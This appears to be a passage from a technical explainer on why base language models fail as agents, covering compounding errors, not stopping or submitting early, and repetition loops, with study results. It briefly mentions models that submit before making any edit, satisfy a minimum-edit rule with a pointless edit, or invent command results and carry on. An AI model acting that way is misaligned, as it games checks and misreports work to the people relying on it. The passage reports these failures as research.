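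To test the remedy, Douglas and colleagues trained a small transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, on a padlock game. The lock has 15 switches, and the player flips one per turn until the switches match a secret code. Ten positions of the code were the same in every game, and the other five were random. The experts in the training data knew the whole code, so the lock opened once they had set the last five switches. The model could learn only the ten fixed positions of the code, but it also learned that the lock opens once someone has set the other five.

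They measured the delusion by comparing the model's predicted chance of success with the true chance, using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions match. Before retraining, the score was 1.386, which is what a model would get if it were certain of success when the true chance was one in four. They then had the model play, labeled its failed games as failures, and retrained it on the results. The score fell to 0.177, so the model had become much better at predicting whether it had succeeded, but the share of games in which it found the code rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. A model trained only on random play found the code in 0.05% of games, so training on expert data had helped a great deal despite the delusion.

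The paper also introduces a related failure, predictor-policy incoherence, in which a model chooses its actions as if someone less competent will take over later. In the paper's example, a player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever comes next, and every other sequence loses. The model learns from players who choose at random and is then prompted with a statement that the game ends in a win.

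Among random players, 1/8 start with a diamond and win, and 1/4 start with a heart and win. A model conditioned on winning therefore opens with a diamond only a third of the time. This correctly predicts how random players who win would open, but it is a poor strategy, because the model continues as a winning player would. After opening with a diamond, it would choose two more and be certain to win. Repeatedly retraining the model on its own winning games raises the share of diamond openings from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that this process leads to an optimal strategy in games of a fixed length with finitely many states and actions, provided the model initially gives every action some chance.

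A base model in an agent loop could have the same problem if its prompt describes an expert or shows only successful examples. It might avoid a rewrite that works only if every later step is right, because many authors in its training data abandoned such rewrites.

The experimental support is weaker than the proof. Douglas and colleagues trained another small transformer on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe. They then had it play as a winner against a random opponent and retrained it twice on 10,000 of its own games. A win scores 1 and a draw 0.5. They measured incoherence as the KL divergence between the model's move probabilities when it is told it will win and when it is not.

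| Stage | Score, moving first | Score, moving second | Incoherence, moving first | Incoherence, moving second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.71 | 0.62 | 4.48 | 6.06 |
| After one round | 0.82 | 0.68 | 4.05 | 5.20 |
| After two rounds | 0.83 | 0.68 | 4.63 | 5.68 |

The model played better, but its incoherence fell and then rose again. The theory guarantees a decrease only in the long run, so this result doesn't contradict it. But it's unclear whether the model improved because it became more coherent or because it had seen more good games.

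### Errors that lead to more errors

Neither paper tested a language model. The closest evidence comes from experiments that put mistakes into a language model's earlier turns and measure what it does next. The question is whether one mistake makes the next more likely, because long tasks would often go wrong even if it didn't. If each step succeeded with a constant probability of 0.99, half of all runs would contain a mistake by step 69.

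In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt lists common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and reports the running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a set in which a chosen proportion were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. A turn counted as correct if the change from the previous total was correct, so a model that inherited a wrong total could still be marked correct.

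Accuracy fell as the proportion of errors in the history rose. It also fell somewhat with length alone, even when the history was flawless, but that decline nearly disappeared in very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. These models still did worse when the history contained mistakes. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of past errors self-conditioning, and attribute it to the model's tendency to produce the most likely completion of its context.

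A wrong total is evidence about the writer, since a transcript with many mistakes probably comes from someone who will make more. This differs slightly from the two-box problem because all the numbers are in the prompt, so the wrong total doesn't point to any hidden fact about them. In both cases, the model draws a conclusion from text in its own turn as if another writer had produced it.

Later experiments show that even a randomly chosen wrong answer in a model's earlier turns can influence its next answer. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, planted such an answer to a multiple-choice question and then asked the question again. On a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, a third of the wrong answers would match the planted one by chance. After five repetitions, between 65% and 94% did, depending on the model. On controversial claims, three leading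 models reversed their usual position in 28% of responses when the opposite view appeared as their own earlier answer, and in 18% when the user expressed it. In coding, though, a wrong suggestion from the user did more damage than five wrong answers in the model's turns.

Sinha and colleagues found one group of models without the problem. Qwen3 models trained to reason at length before answering kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Neither ordinary step-by-step prompting nor asking the model to check its earlier total achieved this.

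Extended reasoning does not always solve this problem, however. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models a wrong solution to a problem and asked them to verify it before writing their own. Accuracy on competition mathematics fell by 10 to 20 percentage points for most of the open-weight models. In a puzzle where the player combines four numbers to make 24, gpt-oss-20b fell from 78% to 42%. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, tested only on mathematics, lost about six points at most. Telling the models that the solution was wrong did not restore their accuracy, and their new answers still resembled the wrong solution in structure.

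The two results may differ because the Qwen3 models in the running-total task did not refer back to their earlier answers in their reasoning, whereas Cheng and colleagues told their models to examine the wrong solution. An agent usually has to read its earlier steps, so it is closer to the second case. Most of the wrong solutions came from other models, but gpt-oss-20b also got gradually worse when it repeatedly revised its own.

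Researchers have found similar effects in agents, but the evidence is less clear. Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed runs and judged that about 48% of failures in the household game and 33% in the online shop, both of which Yao and colleagues had used for ReAct, resembled self-conditioning. They inferred the cause from reading transcripts. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that deleted all but the latest round whenever the history reached 12 rounds. Averaged over eight environments, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 54.4 with the full history to 68.9, and GPT-4o-mini's from 64.6 to 71.1. The deletion also removed real observations, so the old text evidently did more harm than good. Some of that harm could come from the history's length rather than from the model's own actions.

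Training helps when it includes mistakes. Nam and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on ordinary problems did little, but adding planted errors to the training prompts made accuracy after earlier wrong answers 43% higher than ordinary training did. The gains did not reliably carry over to repeated attempts, where the mistakes were the model's own. Cheng and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b to start afresh after detecting an error. On one set of competition problems, this raised its accuracy with a wrong solution in the prompt from 17.5% to 40.6%, still below the 51.9% it reached without one. The model also became worse at using correct solutions.

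### Do base models do the same?

Sinha, Nam, Cheng, Wan and their colleagues all tested post-trained models. (In the tables of Wan and colleagues, "base" means a chat model before the additional training they gave it.) The results of all these studies make it likely that base models have the problem too, but don't show how badly.

The main reason to expect this of base models is that both proposed explanations start from pretraining. If errors lead to more errors because a model continues its context in the most likely way, a model trained only to do that should be affected. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning weakens this tendency, which would explain why errors did not lead to more errors in their reasoning models. Cheng and colleagues also trace the reliance on context to pretraining.

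But post-training can create problems that the base model didn't have. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) compares base and post-trained versions of five model families on 22,267 factual questions. The base models gave between 38 and 104 wrong answers with high confidence, and post-training multiplied that number by 10 to 35. A base model that gives its own guess a low probability might rely on it less later, or it might treat the guess as settled once it is in the context. The comparison covers only single answers, so it doesn't show which happens.

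More direct evidence is scarce. *A Model Can Help Itself* (2025) swaps the openings of solutions to reasoning problems between models. The model labeled "Base Model" scored 34.2% when it continued its own openings and 58.1% when it continued those of a version that had trained on its own output. The text already in the context clearly has a large effect on this model's accuracy. However, a good opening may contain part of the solution, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of errors. "Base Model" may also mean only the model before this extra training, which may not be an untuned model.

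The other case is a purely predictive model of financial markets rather than language. *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (2026) reports on a model pretrained to continue streams of market messages. When it generated 500 messages from its own output, its divergence from real data was 3.1 times as large in the last 25 as in the first 25. Post-training cut this build-up by 26%, while further pretraining made no clear difference. This matches the prediction that more recorded data won't fix the problem, although small independent errors could also have added up to the same divergence.

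## Why does it fail to end its turn, or end the task too early?

An agent has to decide when to end its turn, which it does after every command, and when to end the task, which it does once, by submitting its work. A model can stop too early or too late in either case.

| | Ending a turn | Ending the task |
|---|---|---|
| How often | After every command | Once per run |
| What it depends on | Whether the command is complete | Whether the work is complete |
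| Too late | The model invents the result and carries on | The run reaches its step limit, or the model starts on something else |
| Too early | The scaffold gets half a command, or none | The scaffold gets unfinished work, or none |

Pretraining teaches a model only one signal for stopping, the end-of-text token, and it fits neither decision well.

### The end of a document

The end-of-text token marks the end of a document, and a record of a terminal session rarely ends right after a command, so a base model is unlikely to produce the token at the end of a turn. The token corresponds only slightly better to the end of a task, since a thread about a bug may continue for pages after somebody fixes it, or stop before anyone does.

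Chat models have a separate end-of-turn token partly for this reason. *LIMA* (2023) describes turning a 65-billion-parameter base model into a chat model with 1,000 examples. It puts an end-of-turn token after every message because the base model has no earlier associations with that token.

A mistake at the Chinese company Baidu showed that a base model can learn to stop after an answer. Li, Yuan and Xu (2026), in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, describe a checkpoint they trained on a further 200 billion tokens. Its scores rose on 15 of 16 benchmarks, but its score on BBH, a set of reasoning problems, fell from 47.27 to 25.14. The model often wrote the correct answer and then kept writing, and about 94% of the problems accept only an exact match, so the drop did not show that its reasoning had become worse.

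The cause was a loss mask on the end-of-text token, like the one that post-training applies to the user's messages. Because of this mask, the model learned nothing about where to stop from 200 billion tokens of text. When Li and colleagues trained on the same data and changed only the mask, removing it, the BBH score rose to 66.44, which is strong evidence that the mask was responsible. The model's failure to stop had looked like a loss of reasoning ability, and a strict parser in an agent loop could create the same false impression.

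Base models from other developers also fail to end their outputs. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied reinforcement learning directly to ten base models, using mathematics problems. Early in training, the models often failed to stop and produced irrelevant or very long outputs. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, yet for most of the models, fewer than 5% of outputs were cut off at the length limit even as answers grew longer. Mistral-7B-v0.1 was an exception, and its long outputs were incoherent text in several languages. An output that reaches the length limit may therefore be incoherent, which a better stopping signal would not fix.

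### Why some sampling methods may never stop

Even if a model gives the end-of-text token a reasonable probability, the program that picks the tokens may never choose it. Three common methods consider only the likelier tokens at each step:

- Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token.
- Top-k sampling chooses among the k most probable tokens.
- Nucleus sampling chooses among the smallest group of top tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold.

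Suppose the end-of-text token has a probability of 1% at every step, and ten other tokens are always more likely. Sampling from the full distribution ends the text after 100 tokens on average, and fewer than 1% of texts get past 500. Top-k sampling with k = 10 never ends the text, because it chooses only from the ten most likely tokens.

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, proved that a model certain to stop under full sampling can still produce endless text when the decoding method discards low-ranked tokens. If the probability of the end-of-text token never falls below some positive number ξ, the chance that a text is still going after t tokens is at most (1 − ξ)ᵗ, which shrinks to zero as t grows. They constructed a network that meets this condition but always ranks the end-of-text token last, so any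 method that discards even the single lowest-ranked token at each step will produce an endless text.

The proof uses a network designed to fail, so Welleck and colleagues also measured how often ordinary networks fail. They trained two kinds of small recurrent network (an older design than the transformer) on Wikipedia text. The table gives the percentage of continuations that reached 1,500 tokens, more than ten times as long as the longest training example.

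| Method | Simple recurrent network | LSTM network |
|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Greedy | 12.35 | 1.53 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Nucleus, threshold 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Nucleus, threshold 0.2, end-of-text token always kept | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Greedy decoding failed to end the text by far the most often, while random sampling rarely failed, even at the very restrictive settings tested. With greedy decoding, 37.91% of continuations from GPT-2, a transformer with 117 million parameters, reached a limit of 500 tokens. Welleck and colleagues had first fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia passages that each ended with the end-of-text token, so it had seen plenty of endings. But GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and some of those continuations might have ended after token 500.

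The last row of the table shows their simpler repair, which adds the end-of-text token to the candidates at every step. Discarding other tokens can only raise its share of the remaining probability, so the text is at least as likely to end at each step as the model predicted. This doesn't help greedy decoding, which takes only the top token. For that, they changed the model so that the probability of ending can only rise:

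pₜ(end) = 1 − σ₀ × σ₁ × … × σₜ

Each factor σ is at most 1 − ε, where ε is a small positive number. The product therefore shrinks toward zero, and the end-of-text token eventually becomes the most probable one. In GPT-2, this reduced the share of continuations that reached the limit from 37.91% to zero, but it made the model worse at predicting text, raising perplexity from 20.92 to 27.25.

An agent scaffold can avoid relying on the end-of-text token, for instance by halting at the closing tag of a command, but the same arithmetic applies to the first token of a submission command. Qin and colleagues used nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.95. If that first token always had a probability of 2%, and more likely tokens always filled the first 95%, the model would never submit. They did not test whether this happened, but it could explain some of the missing submissions in their runs.

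### Making an ending more likely as the text grows

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, tried a similar idea without changing the model's weights. They wanted to know how small a change could make a base model answer instructions, so they wrote three rules by hand and combined them with the model's own predictions. For a token w after the text x, the new probability is

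p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) × p_rules(w | x) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. The rules give each token a score, and a score of s multiplies the token's probability by eˢ relative to tokens with a score of zero.

| Rule | Tokens affected | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Favor ending | End-of-text token | 15 × (tokens written so far) / 250 |
| Change fixed tokens | Eight tokens, including the left angle bracket, the vertical bar, "I", "We", "What" and "should" | −3 to −6 |
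| Change fixed tokens | Seven tokens, mostly for line breaks, lists and headings, plus the exclamation point | +1 |
| Discourage reuse | Every token already in the response | −1.5 |

The negative scores in the second rule make the model less likely to copy the markers around the messages or to open with words such as "I" and "should". Hewitt and colleagues found that base models used these words in mistaken refusals.

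The first rule's effect is weak at first but becomes very strong. If the base model gives the end-of-text token a probability of 0.01% throughout, this rule alone raises it to about 0.2% after 50 tokens, 4% after 100, and 94% after 200.

They tested the rules on Llama-2-7B, a base model from Meta, with greedy decoding. A language model judged each response against one from the same base model after instruction tuning on the LIMA examples. A win rate of 50% would mean the two were equally good.

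| Version of Llama-2-7B | Win rate against the tuned model |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 2.4% |
| With all three rules | 24.4% |
| Without the reuse rule | 14.3% |
| Without the fixed token changes | 16.3% |
| Without the end-of-text rule | 10.4% |

Removing the end-of-text rule hurt performance the most, so a good part of the base model's poor results came from not stopping. The model with all the rules still lost about three in four comparisons.

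The rule works because a few paragraphs are enough for most of the test questions. It depends only on length, not on whether the answer is complete. Every response in the test ended within 250 tokens, which would be far too short for an agent that has to write a long file in one command.

### When the output limit ends the turn

A token cap also ends a turn by length, but more crudely. Yu and colleagues at first allowed their base models 512 tokens per command, and 95% of generations hit the cap. Doubling the cap to 1,024 raised the share of generations with a parseable action from 68% to 80%.

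Yu and colleagues describe the capped generations as cut off mid-command. But if 95% hit the cap and 68% were readable, at least 63% were both capped and readable, assuming the two figures come from the same batch. Many models had probably finished one command and were writing something else when the cap stopped them. This would fit the agent that takes JSON tool calls, for which they had turned stop sequences off. Other models evidently needed the extra room, since a higher cap would not have helped a model that had already written a complete command.

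A token cap can cut off a long command as well as output from a model that has missed its stopping point. Raising the cap spares the long commands but lets every runaway generation use more tokens. Qin and colleagues could allow 2,048 tokens per step with little risk because generation normally stopped once a command was complete, well before that limit.

A malformed turn can also end the task early. The agent software that Yu and colleagues used treats a reply with no action as a sign that the work is finished. If their program had passed on an unreadable command as an empty reply, the run would have ended and looked like a genuine failed attempt, so they made the program raise an error instead. After three generated steps, the program deliberately sent an empty reply so that the agent would exit and leave its changes for grading.

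An overloaded server could produce the same false ending. When it refused too many requests, the model's reply came back empty and the run kept only the edits made before the model took over. One model scored zero under these conditions and 0.347 when Yu and colleagues ran it again. Anyone who finds that a base model "gives up" early should first check that the model itself produced the ending.

### Submitting before any edit

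Qin and colleagues gave their models a `<submit/>` tag for ending the task. Some base models used it before changing any source file, which the paper calls submit bias.

The paper doesn't explain this behavior. It may arise because many records of software work describe a diagnosis and then its acceptance, while the edit itself is stored elsewhere. It may also arise because a base model treats its own text as evidence. If the model has written in a thought that a check for an empty list fixes the bug, it may continue as though someone had added the check.

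The scaffold rejects the first empty submission and adds a short hint to edit at least one source file before submitting. The model then continues on its own, and if it submits again without an effective edit, the scaffold accepts the empty result and ends the run. Qin and colleagues gave only one hint so that the score would still reflect what the model could do. They don't report how often the hint led to a repair, so its value is unclear.

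Many runs had the opposite problem and never reached a submission. The table compares base and post-trained versions of two models on SWE-bench Verified. An empty patch means the run ended with no change to grade.

| Percentage of runs | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, base | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, post-trained | MiMo-V2.5, base | MiMo-V2.5, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit submission | 20.57 | 52.17 | 26.81 | 89.02 |
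| Empty patch | 22.63 | 13.04 | 34.67 | 1.60 |
| Bug repaired | 34.23 | 49.40 | 37.70 | 74.00 |

The gap in submissions is large for both models, but post-training may not account for all of it, because the base models ran in the scaffold adapted to text continuation while the post-trained models ran in the original SWE-agent scaffold. Qin and colleagues therefore call the comparison descriptive. The adapted scaffold also rejects the first empty submission and stops after 30 steps, and both rules could lower the base models' submission rates. Post-trained models can also fail to submit, since the post-trained Qwen model submitted in only about half of its runs.

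Both base models repaired the bug in more runs than they submitted. If the figures cover the same runs, the Qwen base model made a correct repair but never submitted it in at least 14% of runs, or two in five of its successes. The MiMo base model did the same in at least 11% of runs, or more than a quarter of its successes. The scaffold must have graded whatever was in the repository when the run stopped. If it had counted only explicit submissions, the Qwen base model would have scored at most 20.57%.

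Most of the runs without a submission probably reached the step limit. In a smaller set of 300 runs per model, the scaffold stopped only 3% of the Qwen base model's runs and 8% of MiMo's for repeating an action. A model can also produce an empty patch because it never starts the repair. The MiMo base model often kept exploring the code without committing to a change, and a hint against early submission doesn't help in such runs.

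### Which decision can the scaffold take over?

A scaffold can handle ending the model's turn almost entirely, because whether a command is complete depends only on its format, which the developer chose.

Whether a task is complete depends on the state of the world and on what the user wanted. In a few tasks, the environment clearly signals success, as when the right combination opens a padlock. Fixing a reported bug usually produces no such signal. The project's existing tests may all have passed while the bug was present, and a test the agent writes will be wrong if the agent has misunderstood the report.

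When a reliable test does exist, a program can find the point at which a task is complete. Yu and colleagues did this by replaying stronger models' finished runs to find the first code change after which the benchmark's own tests passed. Running those tests was the most resource-intensive part of the process, so they used binary search instead of checking every change. Binary search is reliable here only if a working repair stays working, so they used a slower method for runs in which a later change broke it.

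A live scaffold could run the same tests after every edit and stop as soon as they pass. It would keep every repair, including those the model would have broken with later edits. But the score would no longer measure whether the model can stop at the right time, and a developer with a new bug has no such tests.

Without them, a scaffold can enforce a minimum or maximum amount of work. Qin and colleagues do both, with a hint that sets a minimum of one edited source file and a limit on the number of steps. These limits are useful in a benchmark where every task needs a code change and someone grades the result afterward. In ordinary use, a model can satisfy the minimum with a pointless edit, and a run that continues to the maximum can damage a repair that already worked. The minimum is also wrong for some requests, since the right response to a bug report is sometimes to leave the code alone.

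## Why does it repeat the same text or the same action?

A base model may repeat the same sentence until it reaches the output limit, or it may write steps that each look normal but issue the same command. A stop sequence doesn't prevent the repeated command, because each copy is a complete and valid action. In the invented run, the model requested `stats.py` three times within one continuation. With a stop sequence, it could request the file in three separate steps and receive the real file each time.

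### Each copy makes the next more likely

People rarely write the same sentence twice in a row. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) put the rate at 0.02% in a large collection of Wikipedia articles. But a 750-million-parameter model they trained on those articles did it often. When they gave it the start of a passage about a lunar crater and used greedy decoding, it wrote a sentence about the crater's age and one about its location, then repeated the second until the output ended.

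To see why, they pasted a sentence into the context up to 100 times and recorded how likely the model found each token in each copy. Their main measure is the average over the L tokens of the sentence:

TPₙ = (1/L) × Σₗ p(xₙ,ₗ | all text before xₙ,ₗ)

Here xₙ,ₗ is token l of copy n, and copy 0 is the original sentence. They also measured the share of tokens whose probability had risen since copy 0, and the share that had also become the model's top choice. Greedy decoding would choose the tokens in this second group.

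The example sentence below is theirs, but the probabilities are invented.

| | Original | After one earlier copy | After four earlier copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| "love" | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| "oranges" | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| "." | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.96 |
| Average (TP) | 0.095 | 0.375 | 0.87 |
| Tokens that have risen | – | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Chance of the whole sentence | 0.000003 | 0.008 | 0.53 |

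After one copy of "I love oranges", the model is unlikely to start the sentence again, but if it writes "I", greedy decoding will add "love oranges". After four copies, each token of the sentence is the model's top choice, so greedy decoding repeats it indefinitely.

In the experiment, a single earlier copy of a sentence raised the probability of more than 90% of its tokens, even when the sentence was a string of random words. Further copies raised the average probability until it leveled off. Xu and colleagues call this effect self-reinforcement. It was strongest for sentences to which the model initially assigned high probability. Greedy decoding produces such sentences, so a model is especially prone to repeating its own output.

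A model learns to repeat itself even from text with few repeated sentences, partly because copying earlier text is usually a good way to predict what comes next. Names and set phrases recur throughout a document, so if "Crater" followed "South" earlier, it probably will again. The rare documents that repeat whole lines also matter more than their number suggests, because a text that has already repeated a line several times is likely to be one of them.

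Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, showed how few such examples are enough. They trained small transformers on records of walks through a graph, in which the walker sometimes returned to the start. When 0.1% of the records were endless loops, the model behaved almost the same at the start of a walk, but once it had begun to loop, its probability of returning to the start again rose toward 1. Without those records, the probability stayed roughly constant.

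### How the copying works

A transformer's attention heads are components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, and some of them copy earlier text. If the model has just written "I love" and the same phrase appears earlier in the context, a copying head raises the probability of the word that followed it there. Each time the model repeats the sentence, it adds another example of the same continuation for the head to copy.

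Copying heads are only part of the explanation. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) studied Pythia, a family of base models. They gave the 1.4-billion-parameter version the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 ordinary sentences. With greedy decoding, it fell into a repeating cycle in 82% of cases. For each cycle, they then built a second prompt containing only the repeated text, written twice. Both prompts led to the same output, which let them compare how the model produced it in each case.

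After an ordinary opening, the model was confident from the first cycle, and many heads each contributed a little to the repetition. After the prompt with two copies, its confidence started low but rose quickly. In that case, a few heads contributed strongly to the repetition, while others increasingly counteracted it.

Two attention heads promoted repetition in both cases. After an ordinary opening, they peaked only when the context contained two identical sequences. A loop can therefore start for some other reason and continue through copying once there is something to copy. The two cases differed less in the smallest Pythia model, and the results for the largest are less certain because Mahaut and Franzon ran it at reduced numerical precision.

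### Repetition under uncertainty

A model may start looping because it has nothing better to write. Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues tested this in *From Loops to Oops* (2024) by asking models for more facts than exist. One prompt introduces a list of 25 colors in the Olympic rings, which have five. With greedy decoding, the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model almost always gave correct answers first, then invented ones, and finally repeated items it had already listed.

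They describe repetition as the simplest of several fallbacks for a model that lacks the knowledge to continue. Which fallback a model uses depends on its size and training:

- Larger Pythia models repeated less and invented more. When the prompt no longer demanded 25 items, repetitions still fell from 16.4 to 9.7 on average as the models grew, while invented answers rose from 2.9 to 6.2.
- The 6.9-billion-parameter version mostly repeated itself after 2 to 4 billion tokens of pretraining. With more training, it gave more correct answers and also more invented ones.
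- Instruction-tuned models generally repeated less than their base versions but invented more.

These tests used lists and short biographies, not code. If the same pattern holds in agents, an early checkpoint that can't locate a bug would reread the same file, while a later one might open a file that doesn't exist. Inventing a file name is arguably the better failure because, unlike an invented fact in a list, it triggers an error from the real environment, which gives the model new input.

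Pipis and colleagues explain how uncertainty can favor repetition even when the training data favors moving on. Suppose that, at some point in a task, the people in the training records take the step that makes progress 70% of the time and go back over old ground 30% of the time. The right step differs from task to task, and the model can't tell which of n options it is. The best it can do is divide the 70% equally:

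p(each new step) = 0.7 / n, p(going back) = 0.3

With five candidate files to open, each has a 14% probability, which is lower than the probability of rereading the current file. Greedy decoding picks the most likely action, so the model rereads the file. This adds no new information, so the model makes the same choice at the next step.

In one test, an 85-million-parameter transformer had to find a path through a graph with five branches. With greedy decoding, it kept returning to the start and reached the goal in 5.48% of cases, whereas choosing a branch at random would have succeeded in 20%. On an easier graph with shorter branches, it learned which branch to take and the loops disappeared.

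This argument applies to any model trained to predict its data, with or without post-training, if one option is easy to learn and the better ones are hard to tell apart. It also suggests that some loops occur because the model lacks an ability, and that a scaffold could interrupt those loops but not supply the ability.

### Repeating the same action

A base model has learned to continue patterns in its prompt, and an agent's prompt contains its earlier steps. Suppose the model runs a search with a misspelled option, gets an error, and runs the same search again. The environment hasn't changed, so it returns the same error. The prompt now contains two matching blocks of thought, command and observation, and the model continues the pattern by running the search a third time. The scaffold stops the model from inventing the error messages, but real messages reinforce the pattern just as well.

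This is probably closer to Mahaut and Franzon's prompt with two copies than to their ordinary openings. It also resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues describe, in which earlier mistakes make later ones more likely. Worked examples help a base model use the right format through the same tendency to imitate the context, so a scaffold can't simply suppress it.

Yao and colleagues noticed such loops in the first ReAct experiments in 2022. They classified 47% of ReAct's failures on Wikipedia questions as reasoning errors, compared with 16% when the model reasoned without tools. This category includes cases where the model kept generating its previous thoughts and actions, but it also includes other faulty reasoning, so 47% isn't the rate of loops. They saw the loops only with ReAct and suspected that greedy decoding caused them.

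Qin, Huang and colleagues counted how often repetition ended a base model's run. The first time their scaffold detects that a model is repeating an action without making progress, it blocks the action and adds a short hint to try a different approach. If the model falls into the same pattern again, the scaffold ends the run. Each model made three attempts at each of 100 software bugs, and the scaffold ended 9 of the 300 runs (3%) for the Qwen3.5-35B-A3B base model and 24 of 300 (8%) for the MiMo-V2.5 base model.

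These figures understate how often the models looped. They leave out every run that recovered after the hint, and Qin and colleagues don't report how many did. The models also ran under favorable conditions, with random sampling at a temperature of 0.7 and three opening steps from a stronger model's trajectory. The scaffold checks for repeats of the same action, so it can miss a model that changes a search term slightly each time and learns nothing new.

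Of MiMo's 300 runs, 101 ended without any change to the code, and Qin and colleagues describe many of these as prolonged or repetitive exploration. Even if the 101 included every run that the scaffold stopped for repetition, those stopped runs would make up less than a quarter of the 101. Most of the others presumably explored without repeating one command exactly. Models loop much less once their pretraining includes agent trajectories.

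### Temperature

The simplest remedy for a loop is to sample tokens at random, with a temperature setting that controls how random the choice is. The program divides the model's score for every token by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities. A temperature near zero is effectively greedy decoding, and a higher one makes unlikely tokens more probable.

Sampling prevents most repetition in ordinary prose. In continuations of 100 tokens, Xu and colleagues found that 44.2% of four-word sequences were repeats under greedy decoding and 1.4% under nucleus sampling, compared with 1.1% in human text.

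When Mahaut and Franzon established a loop by putting several copies of a cycle in the prompt, nucleus sampling was much worse at breaking it. At thresholds below 0.5, nearly all outputs still contained repetition, although the repeated text was often different. In an agent, this could mean replacing one useless command with another.

Loops of short commands are also less likely to break by chance. Suppose a looping model gives every repeated token a probability of 0.98. In each round, the chance of repeating a 25-token sentence exactly is 0.98²⁵, or about 60%, so the loop soon breaks. For a five-token command, the chance is about 90%. The model could also change direction in the thought it writes before the command, but a reworded thought can still end in the same command.

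In experiments by Ivgi and colleagues, sampling at a higher temperature reduced repetition but also produced more invented answers and fewer correct ones. Graph experiments by Pipis and colleagues show why a higher temperature may not address the cause of repetition. In a version where the training walks also explored wrong branches, the model took 67.4 steps on average at a temperature of 1, while a model that had learned the task perfectly would have needed 24.6. It looped less but still gave too little probability to the right step, so it took many unnecessary steps. An agent limited to 30 steps could run out before finishing its task.

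### Repetition penalties

A repetition penalty lowers the score of every token that has already appeared. Zhu, Hao and Wang (2023), in *Penalty Decoding*, use this form:

p(i) = exp(sᵢ / αᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / αⱼ)

where sᵢ is the model's score for token i, and αᵢ is a number above 1 if the token has appeared before and exactly 1 if it hasn't. They set the penalty to 1.5 and tested it on GPT2-XL, an older base model. On a measure of how varied the text is, greedy decoding rose from 20% to 99%, and people preferred the results to those of five other decoding methods.

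The same penalty could cause serious errors in code. Say an agent has read `stats.py` and has to write that name in a command. The model gives the correct next token a score of 12. A wrong token, which would produce a file name that doesn't exist, gets 9. Without a penalty, the correct token is about 20 times as likely as the wrong one. The penalty lowers the correct token's score to 8, so greedy decoding writes the wrong name. Code also has to repeat variable names, brackets and indentation.

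The format of the agent loop also depends on repetition. A repetition penalty would make the closing tag in Qin and colleagues' scaffold less likely, which could cause the model to run past the end of its turn. Zhu and colleagues tested only English prose, so their results don't show how often this would happen.

They found that a penalty over the whole text can make the text drift off topic, and that a strong penalty can make it end early. They therefore penalize only tokens that appeared in the last 100, and adjust the probability of ending. The shorter window would spare many of the names and tags in an agent's earlier steps, but it would miss most repeated actions, because a long observation usually separates the copies of a command.

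Penalizing repeated whole sentences is more selective, because it keeps useful repetition of words and names. Xu and colleagues trained their model further on artificially repeated sentences, aiming to halve each token's probability from one copy to the next. Under greedy decoding, the share of repeated sentences fell from 14.5% to 2.85%, and the model also became slightly better at predicting normal text. However, a base model with this training is no longer quite untuned, and the penalty would need exceptions for code, where a whole line may have to appear twice.

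### Removing the loop from the model's memory

A transformer stores intermediate results for every token in its context in a key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to compute them again. In *LoopGuard*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that once a model loops, some attention heads concentrate on the last stretch of repeated text. When their program detects a loop, it removes the repeated stretch from the cache and keeps the first 32 tokens, a small sample of the older context and some of the recent text.

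The tests used two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama3.2-1B, with greedy decoding and prompts designed to cause loops. With the full cache, 93.5% to 100% of outputs looped. The deletions reduced this to between 1.3% and 2.7% and shortened the outputs to a little over half their length, because the models now finished by themselves.

The timing of cache pruning mattered. Constant pruning still left 79.8% of outputs looping. Pruning whenever the model had been very confident for several tokens left 35.4%, but it often happened too early, because a model can also be confident when writing routine formatting. The full version prunes only when the repetition has persisted and at least two of three signs are present: few distinct tokens, highly compressible text and high confidence.

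The full cache contains only what the model would otherwise recompute from the same text, so it can't be the original cause of a loop. Deleting entries probably works because it hides the repeated text from the model. This may also be why it helped when Wan and colleagues deleted old rounds from an agent's history.

A small sample of the older context may no longer contain an exact function name or error message that an agent needs. With the deletions, the score rose from 50.5 to 53.6 on a test of questions that require facts from several documents, but editing code demands more precise recall. The method also requires direct access to the cache, which developers don't have if they can reach the model only through a completion interface.

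### Detecting repeated actions in the scaffold

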